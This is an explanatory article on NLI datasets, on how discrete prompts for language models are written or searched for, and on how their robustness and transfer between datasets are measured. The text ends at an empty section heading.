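# How robust discrete prompts are, and whether they carry over between natural language inference datasets

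## Natural language inference, its datasets, and how a language model is asked to do it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undecided given another sentence, the premise. The labels for these three cases are entailment, contradiction and neutral, respectively. Many researchers, especially in older work, call the task recognizing textual entailment.

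Researchers who study prompts have used this task heavily. A prompt here is text added to the two sentences to make a language model respond with a label, and a discrete prompt consists of actual words or word pieces. Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested how much accuracy such prompts lose when they are altered, and whether a prompt made for one NLI dataset still works on another. The answers depend on the datasets, because the largest has over two thousand times as many training pairs as the smallest, and a score that would be respectable on one is worthless on another.

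### The three labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and asked them to write three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The worked example in their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

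- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption does not settle it.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

The correct label is the one a sensible reader would choose using ordinary knowledge of the world, and sensible readers disagree. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of their pairs, and defined the correct or "gold" label as the one chosen by at least three of the five annotators. About 2% of those pairs had no such majority, and researchers normally leave them out. Individual annotators matched the gold label 89% of the time, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024)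 read 40 answers marked wrong from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, on one popular dataset, and found some ambiguity in all of them.

### Seven datasets

The captions corpus of Bowman and colleagues is called SNLI (Stanford NLI). Its premises are short descriptions of visible scenes, which leaves out much of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. The training data of their corpus, MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), covers only five of these genres. The "matched" evaluation pairs come from those five and the "mismatched" pairs from the other five.

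SICK-E is older and smaller. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli and colleagues (2014) collected about 10,000 sentence pairs using a partly automatic process and had crowdworkers label each pair for relatedness and entailment (the "E" in the name). More than half of the pairs (5,595) are neutral, 2,821 are entailments and 1,424 are contradictions, according to the catalogue record *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment*.

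*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of eight language tasks, popularized two small datasets. One of them, RTE, merges the data of four competitions on textual entailment and reduces the labels to two, entailment and not-entailment. In one example, the premise reports the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The hypothesis is true, but the premise does not establish it, so the label is not-entailment.

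The other dataset is the CommitmentBank, or CB. *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) explains how it became an NLI dataset. Each premise is a passage from a newspaper, a novel or a conversation, with a clause embedded under a verb such as "think" or "say", inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a modal. The hypothesis is that clause. For example, "Would you say that Abie was clever?" gives the hypothesis "Abie was clever", which is neutral. At least eight annotators rated how committed the speaker was to the clause, on a scale from −3 to +3. CB labels therefore describe a speaker's commitment, whereas SNLI labels describe what is true of a scene. Jiang and de Marneffe kept a pair only if at least 80% of its ratings fell in one band: 1 to 3 for entailment, exactly 0 for neutral, or −3 to −1 for contradiction.

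The remaining two datasets were designed to mislead models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models labelled a pair "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. Their dataset, HANS, has equal numbers of pairs where this shortcut works and where it fails. It fails, for example, when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence patterns. HANS has two labels instead of three because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for such sentences.

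To build ANLI (*Adversarial NLI*), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a strong model would get wrong. Other people then checked that the label was right. Nie and colleagues did this for three rounds, training a stronger model between rounds. The validation and test sets contain only verified pairs that had fooled the model. The premises are far longer than SNLI's.

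The second-to-last column of the table gives the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that ignores the sentences and always gives the most common label. The baselines are for the test sets unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Dataset | Source of the premises | Pairs (training / validation / test) | Labels and balance | Majority baseline | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
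| SICK-E | Sentence pairs, partly automatic construction | 9,840 in all | 3; 57% neutral, 29% entailment, 14% contradiction | 56.7% | *The SICK dataset* record, Shin and colleagues |
| SNLI | Photo captions | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 3; nearly even | 34.3% | Bowman and colleagues, Williams and colleagues |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 392,702 / 20,000 / 20,000 | 3; nearly even | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched | Williams and colleagues |
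| RTE | News, Wikipedia | 2,490 / 277 / 3,000 | 2; nearly even | 50.3% | Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues |
| CB | Newspaper, fiction, conversation | 250 / 56 / 250 | 3; very few neutral | 50.0% validation, 48.4% test | Jiang and de Marneffe |
| HANS | Generated from patterns | 30,000 for evaluation | 2; exactly even | 50% | McCoy and colleagues |
| ANLI | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 162,865 / 3,200 / 3,200 | 3; even in validation and test, 42% neutral in training | 33.4% | Nie and colleagues |

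An accuracy of 58% would be a strong result on ANLI, but on SICK-E it is one point above what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin et al., 2020), which introduced a widely used program for finding prompts, therefore also tests on balanced versions of SICK-E, where the baselines are 33.3% for three labels and 50% for two. Comparing a SICK-E score with an MNLI score requires knowing which version of SICK-E was used.

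### What one CB example is worth

Ishibashi and colleagues tested whether prompts carry over between datasets by scoring them on CB and MNLI. They used the CB validation set as their test set, so the CB scores come from only a few dozen sentence pairs.

Sources disagree slightly about how many pairs there are. Wang and colleagues list 57 in their table of tasks. Jiang and de Marneffe count 56 (28 contradictions, 23 entailments and 5 neutral pairs), and the dataset card from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, also gives 56. Two CB accuracies that Ishibashi and colleagues report, 68.3% and 95.1%, show that 56 is correct. Each is an average over four runs, so with 56 pairs they correspond to 153 and 213 correct answers out of 224. With 57 pairs the total would be 228, and no whole number of correct answers out of 228 rounds to either figure.

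Each wrong answer therefore lowers accuracy by 1/56, or 1.79 percentage points. A single prompt's accuracy on CB can change only in multiples of this amount, though averages over several prompts can fall in between. On the 9,815 matched validation pairs of MNLI that have a gold label, each wrong answer lowers accuracy by about 0.01 points.

Chance matters more than the step size. If the pairs are drawn at random from a large stock of similar pairs, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, that is 6.7 points on the 56 pairs and half a point on the MNLI set. The same prompt's scores on two independent samples of 56 pairs could easily differ by ten points.

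Only five of the 56 pairs are neutral, so a prompt that never produced the answer "neutral" could still score 91% on CB, while on a dataset with three equal classes it could score at most 67%. For this reason, Wang and colleagues score CB with macro F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the system finds with the share of its guesses at that class that are right, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the three classes. Always answering "contradiction" on the CB test set gives 48.4% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 21.7. Accuracy and macro F1 should not be compared directly, though published comparisons of prompting and other methods on CB sometimes mix them.

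### Asking a model that fills in blanks

RoBERTa, the model in most of the early work on prompts for NLI, is a masked language model. Its developers trained it to predict words hidden in a large body of text from the words on both sides. Given text with a gap, it returns a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 word pieces in its vocabulary, but on its own it does not output a label.

To get an NLI judgement out of such a model, a researcher rewrites the task as a gap to fill. This takes a template, a pattern that fixes the order of the premise, the hypothesis, any added words and the gap (the answer slot). The hand-written template that Ishibashi and colleagues used, which they took from earlier work by Schick and Schütze, puts the hypothesis first. With the first pair about the dogs, the model receives this:

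> There are animals outdoors? | ____, Two dogs are running through a field.

The prompt itself amounts to a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma.

The second ingredient is a verbalizer, which maps words that could fill the slot to labels. Here "yes" stands for entailment, "no" for contradiction and "maybe" for neutral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 in the slot, "maybe" 0.06 and "no" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.72 over the rest of the vocabulary. The researcher compares only the three label words and records "entailment", because "yes" is the most probable of them.

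A verbalizer may also give several words to each label. Shin and colleagues then add up their probabilities:

p(label | prompt) = Σ p(slot = w | prompt), summed over all words w that belong to the label.

Their program picks these words itself, and some of its choices are odd. For contradiction one set included "nobody" and "nor".

A two-label dataset such as HANS requires converting the three labels to two. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable of the three labels and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities before choosing a label made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability.

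The methods described so far leave the model as its developers trained it, which is called frozen-model prompting. The alternative, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on labelled examples of one task, so that its weights (the numbers that determine its output) shift towards giving the right label. In head-based fine-tuning, the researcher attaches a small new classifier to the model and uses no prompt words. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the researcher keeps the template and the verbalizer and trains the model to put the right word in the slot.

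### Asking a model that follows instructions

Most people now use a different kind of model, such as GPT, Claude or an "Instruct" version of Llama, which is first trained to continue text and then to follow written requests. With these models, the user can describe the NLI task and ask for an answer, without rewording it as a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

MERA, a benchmark for Russian, includes a task much like CB, with ten differently worded prompts. One of them, in translation, tells the model to determine how the hypothesis relates to the situation and to output only 1 if it follows, 2 if it contradicts the situation, or 3 if it does not depend on it. An English prompt for CB appears in *Evaluations/llama 70B on Commitment Bank* (2024), one user's test of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the 56 validation pairs. It tells the model to decide "whether to agree with the hypothesis" and to respond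 with 2 for support, 0 for oppose or 1 for neutral.

These digits are also a verbalizer, and they are easy to get wrong. In the SuperGLUE files on Hugging Face, 0 means entailment, 1 contradiction and 2 neutral. An evaluator who compared the model's digits with the file's without translating them would mark every correct answer wrong.

A third arrangement falls between these two. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They presented each pair as a multiple-choice question with lettered options and took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. With no solved examples in the prompt, the models did rather badly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. One solved example improved the scores a great deal, and the gains had levelled off by about ten examples. A modern prompt may thus include whole labelled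 NLI pairs alongside the instruction.

Developers of large models rarely publish NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found only one major release that included any, GPT-3 in 2020, and its score covered one part of ANLI. Most of what is known about recent models and NLI prompts comes from separate studies, each with its own prompt wording, method of extracting the answer and subset of the data.

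## What a discrete prompt is and how one is written or found

Before RoBERTa processes a text, it replaces each token (a word or word piece) with an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers learned in training. A discrete prompt is a string of tokens from the vocabulary, so it can only use embeddings the model already has. A soft prompt consists of vectors used in place of token embeddings, and training can set them to any values, including ones that match no token's embedding.

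That freedom makes soft prompts easier to improve, because the program can shift every number slightly in whichever direction lowers the error. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists three drawbacks: people cannot read a soft prompt, it works only with the model it came from, and training it requires the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each number. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often do not provide gradients.

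A discrete prompt can be used with any model that accepts text. But words cannot be adjusted gradually, so a program searching for a prompt has to try whole words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of five tokens, and search methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

### Training the text or training the weights

With a frozen model, the only way to improve results is to change the prompt text or the verbalizer, whereas prompt-based fine-tuning updates only the model's weights and leaves the prompt text unchanged.

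Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, developed the best-known version. A cloze question is a sentence with a gap to fill. For MNLI they wrote two templates, which differ only in whether quotation marks surround the sentences, and two verbalizers, "Right/Wrong/Maybe" and "Yes/No/Maybe". (The label numbers in their paper pair "Yes" with contradiction, which must be a slip.) The search space is thus four combinations that seemed sensible to two people. The model's raw score s for each label's word in the slot becomes a probability over the labels:

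q(label) = exp(s(label)) / Σ exp(s(label′)), summed over all labels label′.

Training adjusts the weights to maximize q of the correct label. Schick and Schütze also include a very small amount of ordinary gap-filling training so that the model keeps its general language ability.

Before any training, the four combinations averaged 39.1% on MNLI's matched pairs, and the best reached 43.8%, not far above the majority baseline. With 100 labelled examples, the full method reached 74.7%, while head-based fine-tuning on the same examples reached 47.9%. Some of that gain does not come from prompts, because the full method also uses several fine-tuned models to label many unlabelled pairs and trains a final classifier on them.

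The words of a prompt matter much less when the model's weights are fine-tuned. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a template with no prompt words, only the sentences and the slot. With 16 training examples per label, it scored an F1 of 91.2 on CB, against 90.6 with hand-written words. On matched MNLI, accuracy was about five points lower without the words (61.6% against 66.5%). With frozen weights and only a prompt, the same model scored an F1 of 51.2 on CB and 48.0% accuracy on MNLI.

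This distinction is easy to miss in Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison of "manually-written prompts" with prompts found by a program. Their manual prompt scored 95.1% on CB after training on 200 examples, but that training changed RoBERTa's 355 million weights, not the prompt's question mark, bar and comma. The program instead found new strings of words for a model whose weights stayed fixed. The comparison therefore varies both whether a person or a program chose the words and whether the weights changed.

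### AutoPrompt, step by step

The program in that comparison is AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues designed to find out what a frozen model already knows. It needs labelled examples and access to the model's gradients. Its NLI template is:

> premise ____ T T T hypothesis

Each T is a trigger token, and every input uses the same trigger tokens. Shin and colleagues tried one to five of them for NLI, and Ishibashi and colleagues tried up to ten. At the start, every T is another blank.

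The program rates a set of trigger tokens by the probability that the model gives to the correct label, summed over that label's words. To improve one trigger token, it could put each of the 50,000 vocabulary items in that position and run the model every time. Shin and colleagues avoid this with an estimate. Let e_old be the embedding of the current token, e_w the embedding of a possible replacement w, and g the gradient of log p(correct label | prompt) with respect to the embedding at that position. For small changes,

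log p(after the swap) ≈ log p(before) + (e_w − e_old) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Since e_old · g is the same for every replacement, ranking the replacements takes only one product each:

score(w) = e_w · g.

The k tokens with the highest scores become the candidates. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model.

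The estimate can be badly wrong, though, because swapping one word for another is not a small change. The program therefore runs the model with each of the k candidates and keeps the one that actually gives the highest probability. To illustrate one swap with invented numbers, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, g = (0.25, −0.50), k = 2, and the correct label currently has a probability of 0.40.

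| Token | Embedding | Score | Estimated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.00 | | 0.40 |
| "concrete" | (0.6, −0.9) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| "nobody" | (1.0, −0.4) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| "the" | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.34 | never computed |

The estimate for "concrete" is 0.40 × e^0.60 = 0.73. When the program runs the model, "concrete" is worse than the current token, and the program puts "nobody" in the position instead. "The" is not on the candidate list, so the program never tries it, even if it would have been the best choice.

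The program repeats such swaps over many batches of examples, scoring candidates on different examples from those used to compute the gradient. It checks the prompt on held-out development data after each round and returns the best prompt found. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure is sometimes brittle.

AutoPrompt also chooses the label words. It first trains a small classifier to predict the label from h, the vector that the model computes at the slot just before turning it into word probabilities:

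p(label y | h) ∝ exp(h · v_y + β_y),

where the vector v_y and the number β_y are what the classifier learns for label y. It then feeds the classifier, in place of h, the output embedding of every word in the vocabulary. This is the vector by which the model multiplies h to get that word's score. If a word's output embedding points the same way as v_y, then slots typical of label y will tend to make that word probable. The highest-scoring words become the label's words.

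Shin and colleagues also tested BERT, an older masked language model. Its words for contradiction were "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor". Those for entailment were "Agency" and the word endings "found" and "ways", and those for neutral were the endings "ponents", "lary" and "uated". When RoBERTa answered "contradiction" on balanced SICK-E, it was right 84.9% of the time, against 65.1% for "entailment" and 57.3% for "neutral". Shin and colleagues suggest that the method works better for ideas that are easy to express in ordinary words.

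### Results on SICK-E

The table gives accuracy on the three versions of the SICK-E test set. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the frozen model's internal vectors.

| Method | Standard | Balanced, three labels | Balanced, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 56.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa with AutoPrompt | 65.0 | 69.3 | 87.3 |
| BERT with AutoPrompt | 62.3 | 55.4 | 85.7 |
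| RoBERTa, linear probe | 72.6 | 49.4 | 91.1 |
| BERT, linear probe | 68.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.7 | 84.0 | 95.6 |

The most impressive result is the 69.3% on the balanced three-label version, which is more than double the baseline and 20 points above the linear probe, with no change to the model's weights. On the other two versions, the linear probe scores higher. Shin and colleagues call the two-label result comparable to a fine-tuned BERT, which is generous given the eight-point gap.

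The 65.0% on the standard version is only 8.3 points higher than always answering "neutral" would score. Shin and colleagues explain that when the training data is unbalanced, AutoPrompt often finds words that simply make the most common label more likely. In their preliminary tests on RTE, neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt's did much better than chance.

### What the prompts look like

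AutoPrompt's prompt for BERT inserts "concrete", the word ending "pathic" and "workplace" between the premise "Two dogs are wrestling and hugging" and the hypothesis "There is no dog wrestling and hugging". Ishibashi and colleagues' prompts for RoBERTa on CB are longer and no clearer. Three of their four are below, each with its accuracy on the 56 validation pairs. A blank marks a position where the search never replaced the starting blank.

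| Trigger tokens | Some of the words for entailment | Some of the words for contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagnoses undert fueling Hist setups prev bound advertisers paper records | 1930, 1830 | contradict, straight | 75.0% |
| strikers ____ ____ Ever Want 士 Console Encyclopedia Sie ANC | 1927, 1897 | skeptics, squarely | 69.6% |
| maximize useful courts ____ malink rooms Scrib home interested Service | 4000, 1830 | yet, preferring | 57.1% |

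"Contradict" and "skeptics" make some sense as words for contradiction, but all four prompts use years from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as words for entailment, which makes no sense. Each prompt came from its own sample of 200 CB examples, and the best prompt got ten more answers right out of 56 than the worst.

A discrete prompt is readable only in that it is made of characters. No person would have written these prompts, and a reader cannot tell from them which words matter or whether they would work on another dataset.

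### Why researchers adopted it anyway

AutoPrompt was appealing partly because it produces a line of text for each task, so one copy of a large model can serve all tasks, whereas fine-tuning produces a new copy for each one.

AutoPrompt's other attraction was its performance with little data. Shin and colleagues first reported that, for RoBERTa, it did substantially better than fine-tuning with hundreds to thousands of training examples, on both sentiment and NLI. They later found a bug in those experiments. In the corrected results, fine-tuning does better on sentiment, but AutoPrompt can still do better on NLI. Its advantage is clearest with only 10 examples, where its average was higher for both BERT and RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, AutoPrompt's results also varied less across ten random samples of training data, while fine-tuning sometimes failed outright. This NLI evidence all comes from the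 balanced version of SICK-E, and Ishibashi and colleagues did not find the same advantage on CB or MNLI.

### Searching without gradients

RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, needs no gradients from the model that will use the prompt. Its search space is every sequence of two tokens, or of five, from the vocabulary. A second, small language model writes the prompt one token at a time, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts a small added layer inside it until its prompts score well. For classification the reward starts from a gap:

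gap = p(correct label) − the highest p among the wrong labels.

The gap is positive when the model's answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Deng and colleagues multiply it by a large factor when the answer is right. They do this because rewarding probability alone can lead to prompts that push every input towards one class.

With RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class, Deng and colleagues' five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven sentiment and topic datasets, compared with 56.7% for AutoPrompt and 69.5% for fine-tuning. None of the seven is an NLI dataset. These prompts are also gibberish. One, for changing the sentiment of a sentence, reads "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When they restricted the search to fluent text, performance on the sentiment-changing task fell sharply.

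Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Lottery Prompts for Pre-trained Language Models*, used a search space small enough to test every prompt. They took the 200 most common English words and formed every sequence of a noun or pronoun, a verb, and a preposition, adjective or adverb, which gives 76,725 prompts. For a typical dataset, they scored every prompt on 1,000 training examples, which takes nearly 77 million predictions. To correct for a prompt's bias towards some label, they divided each label's probability by its probability when the input is empty.

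For RoBERTa-large, the best prompt on SNLI was "I get really", which scored 56.9%, and the best on RTE was "keep like always", which scored 60.0%. Choosing the best of so many prompts tends to overstate how good it is. If all 76,725 prompts were guessing independently, the best would still score about 57% on 1,000 balanced two-label examples and about 40% on three-label ones. The SNLI prompt scored far above what luck can produce, but the RTE prompt scored only about three points above it. Chen and colleagues keep the ten best prompts instead of one and, for each new input, use whichever makes the model most certain compared with an empty input. Prompts they chose on one NLI dataset still lost between three and ten points on another.

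### Letting a language model write the instruction

Gibberish is a by-product of searching token by token. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, searched among whole instructions in plain English. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), gives a language model a few input-output pairs from a task and has it propose instructions that could have produced them. It then looks for the instruction ρ with the highest average score over question-answer pairs (Q, A):

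ρ* = argmax over ρ of E[f(ρ, Q, A)].

The score f is either 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the log-probability of the correct answer, which can distinguish between two instructions that both get everything wrong. To save computation, APE tests all candidates on a few examples and only the promising ones on more. It can also have the model write variations on the best candidates, but this brought little improvement. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, later ran APE with GPT-3.5 and found that the instructions carried over well between MNLI and ANLI, and between RTE and HANS.

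Later methods changed how the model proposes the next candidate. As *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) summarizes them, OPRO shows the model earlier instructions with their scores, EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts, and MIPRO searches for instructions and solved examples together. ProTeGi has a model describe what went wrong on a batch of errors, then uses the description to edit the prompt. Its creators called this description a textual gradient because it has the same role as g in AutoPrompt. InstructZero is partly a soft-prompt method, since it searches over soft prompts that an open model turns into readable instructions for a closed one.

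*StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on NLI, using the 7-billion-weight Gemma model and 16 training examples per label. Its own method uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write instructions, and goes back to an earlier copy of that model when the prompts get worse.

| Method | RTE | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 64.0 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
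| Soft prompt | 51.6 | 34.9 | 55.8 |
| RLPrompt | 67.3 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| ProTeGi | 73.2 | 56.6 | 61.3 |
| APE | 78.6 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| StablePrompt | 81.5 | 63.3 | 74.1 |

All the searched discrete prompts beat the hand-written one on RTE and SNLI, and none of them did on MNLI. Kwon and colleagues write that StablePrompt was best on every task except QNLI, but their own MNLI figures contradict this. StablePrompt's scores are also somewhat too high, because they tested the five prompts with the highest reward and reported the best result. Luck in the search also affects the scores. ProTeGi's SNLI accuracy, for example, had a standard deviation of 12.3 points across three runs.

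GEPA is the most prominent recent optimizer. It runs the current instruction on a few examples, shows a language model the inputs, the answers and feedback on them, and asks it to write a better instruction. The default request, reproduced in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), tells the model to identify the input format and infer a detailed task description. GEPA can also merge two instructions that descend from the same ancestor, although *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) notes that its creators left open when to do so.

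According to *GEPA* (2025), the method beat reinforcement learning on the model's weights by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs, and beat MIPROv2, the successor to MIPRO, by more than 10%. A frozen model with a better prompt outscored a model with retrained weights, the reverse of what Logan and colleagues found for RoBERTa-large. The two studies used very different models, tasks and prompts, and a prompt can now be a page of explanation instead of ten unrelated tokens.

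*SPLICE* (2026) points out that in DSPy, a programming toolkit that includes the optimizers MIPROv2 and GEPA, optimization changes the instruction and the solved examples but not the layout of the input fields or the answer format. Similarly, in AutoPrompt a person fixes the order of premise, slot and hypothesis, and the program supplies the words in between.

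## What it means for a prompt to be robust, and how that is measured

Researchers use "robust" for at least four properties of a prompt, and a prompt can have one without the others. Ishibashi and colleagues tested all four.

| Property | What the researcher changes | What should happen | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability to prompt wording | The words of the prompt | The model's answers stay the same | Shuffled or deleted prompt words |
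| Stability to meaning-preserving changes | The sentences to be judged, leaving the correct answer as it was | The model's answers stay the same | Rewrote hypotheses by hand |
| Response to label-changing edits | The sentences to be judged, so that the correct answer is different | The model's answers change to the new correct ones | Edited hypotheses by hand to reverse the label |
| Transfer | The dataset | The prompt does about as well as one made for the new dataset | Used CB prompts on MNLI and MNLI prompts on CB |

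One pair from their test shows both kinds of edit. The premise mentions "the Wither's eldest boy", so the hypothesis "The Wither's only had daughters" is a contradiction. An annotator's rewrite, "The Wither's did not have sons", keeps that label, while "The Wither's had a boy" changes it to entailment.

Stability alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a prompt that made the model answer "contradiction" to every pair would be perfectly stable when annotators rephrased the hypotheses. Only the label-changing edits would reveal the problem. AutoPrompt has a mild version of this fault, since it tends to favour the most common label on unbalanced data.

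What counts as a fair change to the prompt is also open to dispute. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tests only fluent prompts with the same meaning, and leaves out deletion and shuffling because a damaged prompt ought to do worse. That standard is sensible for written instructions, but it cannot apply to AutoPrompt's strings. "Strikers", "Ever", "Want" and "Encyclopedia" in a row have no meaning to preserve, so such a prompt can be robust to changes in wording only in the sense that it tolerates damage.

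### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

A wrong answer after a change intended to preserve meaning counts against a prompt only if the correct answer stayed the same. In NLI, changing one word can change the correct label. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", but replacing "animals" with "puppies" makes the pair neutral.

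Many programs that test models in this way swap words for near-synonyms and accept the result if a similarity score is high enough. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two of them on reviews. One, TextFooler, turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier studies had often asked people whether the two texts were "similar", and people may well say yes for any two sentences that differ by a few words. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserved the meaning, and proposed 4 as the pass mark. The two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. With tighter similarity thresholds and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate at fooling the model fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter filter probably rejected some good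 substitutions too, but much of the models' apparent fragility came from bad test items.

NLI data has the same problem. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 methods of altering text to several language tasks, including MNLI and RTE, and showed the results to five annotators. Only about 10% of the altered examples kept their original label according to at least four of the five. If each annotator independently matched the gold label 89% of the time, as in SNLI, about one in ten unaltered pairs would also fail this test, compared with about nine in ten altered examples.

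Edits made by hand still need to be checked, because they can change a text's correct label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in texts until a sentiment classifier got them wrong. Other people then judged that only 58% of these successful edits had kept the original sentiment.

Recent studies often use a language model to check that changes to a prompt are harmless. In *Brittlebench*, which measures how much altering questions changes models' scores, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples of the four kinds of change most likely to do harm, such as typos and deleted function words. It found five failures, including cases where the change had split "greater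 than" or deleted "of". Three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. This is good evidence that few of the changes do harm, but GPT-5 is also one of the models under test, and none of the eight benchmarks is an NLI dataset, where small words such as "not", "only" and "some" often decide the label.

The result also depends on what the judge is asked. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, reports that its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated every formatting change as preserving the meaning, but only 74% of word-level changes. The edits differed from those in Brittlebench, but "does this mean the same?" is also a stricter question than "is the answer the same?". The tool's developers also measured edit distance, the amount of text that changed, since a method could otherwise pass by changing almost nothing.

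An NLI model can also judge whether a rewording keeps the meaning, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses one to check reworded medical cases. In a study of NLI prompts this would be circular, because the judge might make the same mistakes the study is looking for. The paper justifies its choice by stating that 38% of the changes Morris and colleagues examined altered the meaning, but that figure is for changes that introduced grammatical errors.

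### Rate of degradation, and how much a prompt has to lose

Ishibashi and colleagues summarize most of their tests with the rate of degradation (RoD), which they took from a paper on solar panels:

RoD = 1 − (average accuracy after the change / average accuracy before it).

An RoD of 0 means no loss of accuracy, and a negative RoD means that accuracy improved. The averages cover several prompts, so one prompt's gain can hide another's loss. When RoD is applied to transfer, the two accuracies come from different datasets with different baselines.

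*Robust Onion* (2026), a study of image models, uses the same ratio (subtracted from 1) and describes it as independent of absolute performance and therefore comparable across models and datasets. That is roughly fair for object detection, where guessing scores close to zero. In NLI, guessing among three equally common labels scores 33.3%, so the ratio is misleading for such comparisons.

Suppose that a change to the wording lowers one prompt's accuracy from 90% to 81% and another's from 40% to 36%. Both have an RoD of 0.10, so by that measure they are equally robust. But the first prompt lost 9 of its 56.7 points above chance, or about 16%, while the second lost 4 of its 6.7, or 60%.

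A prompt near chance can therefore look robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. This floor effect matters for Ishibashi and colleagues' results. Their AutoPrompt prompts averaged 37.7% on MNLI, against a majority baseline of about 36%. If a change had reduced the model to random guessing, the RoD would still have been only 0.12. Deleting one token gave an RoD between −0.01 and 0.03 on MNLI, depending on the token's position, and between 0.04 and 0.13 on CB, where AutoPrompt averaged 68.3%. Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that robustness to deletion depends heavily on the dataset, but the MNLI prompts could hardly have shown a large loss after any change. They list as a limitation that the gap in accuracy between methods could have affected the results.

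*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same objection to a similar measure for medical images, because it includes the chance-level part of accuracy "that cannot be lost". The remedy is to divide by the margin over chance:

share of margin lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy).

When accuracy is near chance, the ratio's denominator is tiny, so one or two answers can change the result a lot. The ratio also depends on how the researcher defines chance. On the CB validation pairs, a fall from 70% to 60% loses 27% of the margin over random guessing, but half of the margin over the majority baseline of 50%. Reporting the accuracies beside the ratio lets readers work out either figure.

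### Comparing several prompts

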